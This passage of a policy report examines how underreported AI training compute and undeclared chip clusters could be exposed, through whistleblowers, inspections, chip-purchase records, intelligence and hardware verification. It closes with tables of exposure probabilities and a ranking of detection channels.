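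Reinforcement learning makes underreported compute even harder to detect. In this stage of training, the developer rewards a model for good answers, and the model may generate many attempts at each problem. The compute used depends on the number of attempts, which leaves little trace in the finished model.

Researchers can also estimate compute from a model's abilities, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a developer could report a third of the compute it used and attribute the difference to a year's progress. The real rate is uncertain, and Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, names it as the main source of doubt in his team's estimate of how much restrictions on compute would slow AI development.

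Outside estimates could therefore expose a tenfold understatement and might justify questions about a fivefold one, but they can't settle a dispute over a factor of three. Open models give researchers more to work with, but a false declaration would probably matter most for closed ones.

### Insiders at AI companies

The engineers who run a large training job know how many chips it uses and for how long. They may never see the declaration, which a lawyer or policy officer may prepare from a summary. Perhaps a few dozen people would know both the compute used and the compute declared. Any of them could use the training logs to prove that the declaration was false, much as photographs of a pipe proved that the *Caribbean Princess*'s record book was false.

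Employees who notice underreported compute can report it to the AI Office, which runs a confidential channel for breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report such breaches. California's act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. An infrastructure engineer who noticed a false compute figure might fall outside that group and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Neither the European nor the Californian rules offer a reward.

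Whistleblower protection without a reward did little for employees in the corporate cases, and AI companies have given their staff reasons to be cautious about reporting. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 report that some leading developers had suppressed whistleblowers.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes a reward modelled on the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. How well this worked would depend on the size of the fine. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 for reporting one, which might not replace a year's pay for a senior AI engineer. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million, which would make the reward €60 million to €180 million.

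Scher also proposes that developers periodically submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, confirming that no banned research is under way. A regulator could do the same for compute by having the head of training and the data-centre manager sign the declared total. More people would then know both the true and declared figures, and each signatory would risk a penalty for signing a false one.

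At an undeclared cluster, builders and electricians know that the site exists, but they may think it is an ordinary data centre and not know whether its owner should have declared it. The people who understand that it is secret are likely to be few and carefully chosen. In a state project, they may also have nobody in their own country to report it to, as in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects, and suggests guaranteeing asylum to their families as well. That would remove one of a government's strongest threats against potential whistleblowers, though they would still have to get out of the country.

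Regime collapse might eventually open a state's logs, but nobody can plan on it happening soon.

### What happens when AI does the research

AI companies are automating parts of their own research. If this lets a developer run a secret project with 20 people instead of 200, insiders are less likely to expose it. On Grimes's higher estimate of how often people talk, the yearly risk of a leak would fall from about 5% to 0.5%. Neither number is reliable, but it is hard to dispute that a smaller team lowers the risk. The remaining 20 would probably also be senior, well paid and deeply involved, and so less likely to talk.

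Automating research should remove fewer potential whistleblowers from an understated run than from an undeclared cluster. Few people know both the true and declared figures for an understated run even now, and automation doesn't remove the lawyer who files the declaration or the manager who approves the budget. At an undeclared cluster, automation would remove researchers, who are better witnesses than the electricians who installed the power transformers because they understand the project's purpose.

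Scher argues that automation both hinders and helps verification. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections. Inspectors could demand a complete record of what a company's AI systems did, which they could hardly do with its staff. Such records help only at sites that inspectors can enter, and only if the company cannot edit them first. Automation therefore makes access to known data centres more valuable but does little to help inspectors find unknown ones.

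### How well could a state hide a cluster?

Scher judges that AI research appears harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. The paper supports this with a single sentence, which argues that chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint and that research needs relatively few of them. It also cites Barnett (2025), who found that around half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models had each required the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop.

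Eight H100s need about 11 kilowatts and could do that much computing in less than four days. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable, and nothing in the historical record contradicts this. But the training run in the example is about 300,000 times larger. Scher notes that ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scales, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need more compute and become easier to detect. His comparison with weapons programmes therefore applies much better to small experiments than to a cluster of 100,000 chips.

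A large cluster would leave records outside its owner's control, held by the manufacturer that sold the chips, the contractors that built the site, and the utility or fuel supplier that provides its energy. The EU already requires most data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use every year, but exempts those used only for defence. An intelligence service could combine such records with satellite images and intercepted messages. Scher adds that financial intelligence might reveal chip rentals or unusual hiring.

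The best precedent is comparing chip purchases with a customer's capacity, as in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Verifiers can do this only if they know who bought the chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other country's cooperation. A state that makes its own chips could keep its sales records secret, so verifiers would need access to its factories.

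*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an imagined 2029 agreement between the United States and China. It is a recommendation written as a story, and the group says it isn't its best guess about the future. Comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post, quote the group's estimate of how much compute China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 80% interval is 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, assuming China began a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the plan competently.

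These percentages sound reassuring until one converts them into chips. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029.

| Hidden compute | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Project assumed in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Median quoted in the comments | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 4.7 × 10^27 |
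| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 8.7 × 10^27 |

Even at the low end, the hidden cluster would be twice the size of the one in the example. The assumed project would have somewhat less compute than smugglers may have moved into China by the end of 2025.

A warning in the comments says that the median does not yet account for detection. The United States could also be suspicious long before it had "unambiguous evidence", as it was about Sverdlovsk. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, says that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is roughly the high end of the interval. Rodriguez and Cox say in a summary of the plan that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. That figure describes where chips are now, and a state preparing to cheat would have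 a reason to move some of them.

Larsen reports that members of the forecasting team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. Their estimate assumes that the United States enforces the plan well. The SEC's record with Madoff is a reason to treat that as the optimistic case.

Slow detection is less of a problem for the plan than for a rule about a single training run. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a state with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. If the 9-year median of the historical cases applied, the chance of exposure within ten years would be 54%. At a 15% yearly chance, it would be 80%. Either way, a large risk would remain. In the scenario, the governments don't become very confident that no covert project exists until 2040,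 and then with the help of lie detectors and inspection technology that still have to be developed.

### What would have to be built

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation, describe six layers of verification for AI runs that use thousands of chips for months. The layers are meant to work largely independently, so that cheating one does not defeat the others. The working paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

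| Layer | How it could expose a false declaration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they ran for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | They intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared run | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | They estimate the total compute, which has to match the declared uses | Developers could design code or data to mislead the checks |
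| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the true figure or the hidden site | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three depend on people. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. The hardware methods could be much more precise, but cheaters will probably be able to get around them until researchers have solved several problems and tested the equipment against determined attackers.

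For the understated run, the power-meter layer comes closest to what a regulator needs. The developer would declare every use of the cluster, and inspectors would repeat a random sample of the work on a small cluster that both sides trust. Matching results would show that the sampled work was real. Inspectors would then use the sensors to check whether the declared work accounted for all the compute the site had performed. This would address the weakness of the electricity bill, because the developer would find it much harder to attribute undeclared compute to invented customers. Engineers still have to learn to predict accurately how much power a given workload should use.

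To find an undeclared cluster, verifiers would instead need an inventory of chips that starts at the factory, and inspections to check that chips are where their owners say. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how this would work under the AI Futures Project's plan. Factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would enter the size of each training run in a public database and have to prove what code they were running.

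Cost does not seem to be the obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the plan would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology will take one or two years to prepare. Both sources describe the plan sympathetically, and nobody has yet shown that the equipment would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

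Secrecy may be harder to overcome than cost. War on the Rocks points out that each added measure of assurance can expose strategically valuable information, while limiting what inspectors see leaves more room for doubt. Better analysis makes this conflict worse, because data that reveal the size of a training run may also reveal how a developer trains its models. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the hardest to verify.

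Some useful measures need no new technology. A regulator could post full-time inspectors at the largest developers, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. It could also require developers to preserve their training logs, and get chip counts and energy records directly from suppliers. Inspectors could then check the logs against the suppliers' records, which the developer did not write.

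### The chance of exposure before a run ends

A 90-day run with a month of preparation takes about four months. The constant hazard rates used for the historical cases give the following chances of exposure. The middle column adds a year to build the cluster, because an undeclared site must also be kept secret during construction.

| Assumption | Within 4 months | Within 16 months | Within 3 years |
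|---|---|---|---|
| Median lag of 12 months | 21% | 60% | 88% |
| Median lag of 12 months for a third of cases, and the rest never exposed | 7% | 20% | 29% |
| Yearly chance of 15% | 5% | 19% | 39% |
| Median lag of 9 years | 3% | 10% | 21% |

For example, if the median time to exposure is 12 months, the chance of going four months without exposure is 0.5^(4/12), or 79%, so the chance of exposure in that time is 21%. Under all four assumptions, the developer would most likely finish the run before anyone exposed it.

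The figures are illustrations, because the rates come from frauds against employers, corporate frauds, convicted cartels and 15 famous cases, not from AI compute. The rates are also probably not constant over so short a period, because colleagues may need months to notice that two figures differ, while a customer's sudden purchase of 100,000 chips is most conspicuous at the start.

The two scenarios also differ in timing. If a developer files its false figure at the end of a run, there is no false report to expose during the run. Exposure afterwards can still be useful because a regulator can impose the safety duties that the developer avoided, but it may be too late if the model has already been released or stolen. The owner of an undeclared cluster has to keep it secret from the first chip order onwards, which gives outsiders more time to stop the run.

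### Which channels to rely on

The ranking below assumes the 100,000-chip run and the laws and technology of December 2026. The second scenario adds a hypothetical duty to declare the cluster. The speeds are judgements based on the historical and smuggling cases. The confidence ratings show how confident we are that each channel would expose the concealment at roughly the speed given.

An insider ranks first for the understated run because logs could prove the case almost immediately, but whether anyone would speak is unpredictable. If regulators routinely compared training logs with independent records, inspection would rank first instead, since inspectors with access were the fastest channel in North Korea and Iraq. Purchase records rank first for the undeclared cluster because they exist before the run starts. A cluster of a few thousand chips would be much harder to find by any of these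 methods and could easily stay hidden for years.

| Scenario | Rank | Channel | Expected speed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated run | 1 | Insider with training logs | Weeks to a few years | Low to medium |
| Understated run | 2 | Regulator that compares logs with chip and power records | Months after it starts to look | Medium if it looks, low at present |
| Understated run | 3 | Outside researchers who estimate compute from the model | Months after release | Low, except for understatements of about tenfold |
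| Understated run | 4 | Power data or satellite images alone | Unlikely to expose it | High that they would not be enough |
| Undeclared cluster | 1 | Chip purchases compared with known data centres | Several months to two years | Medium, lower if the state makes its own chips |
| Undeclared cluster | 2 | National intelligence, including satellite images | One to several years | Medium |
| Undeclared cluster | 3 | Outside researchers with commercial images and public records | One to several years, if the site is new | Low to medium |
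| Undeclared cluster | 4 | Insider in a firm | One to ten years | Low |
| Undeclared cluster | 5 | Defector from a state project | Ten years or more | Low |
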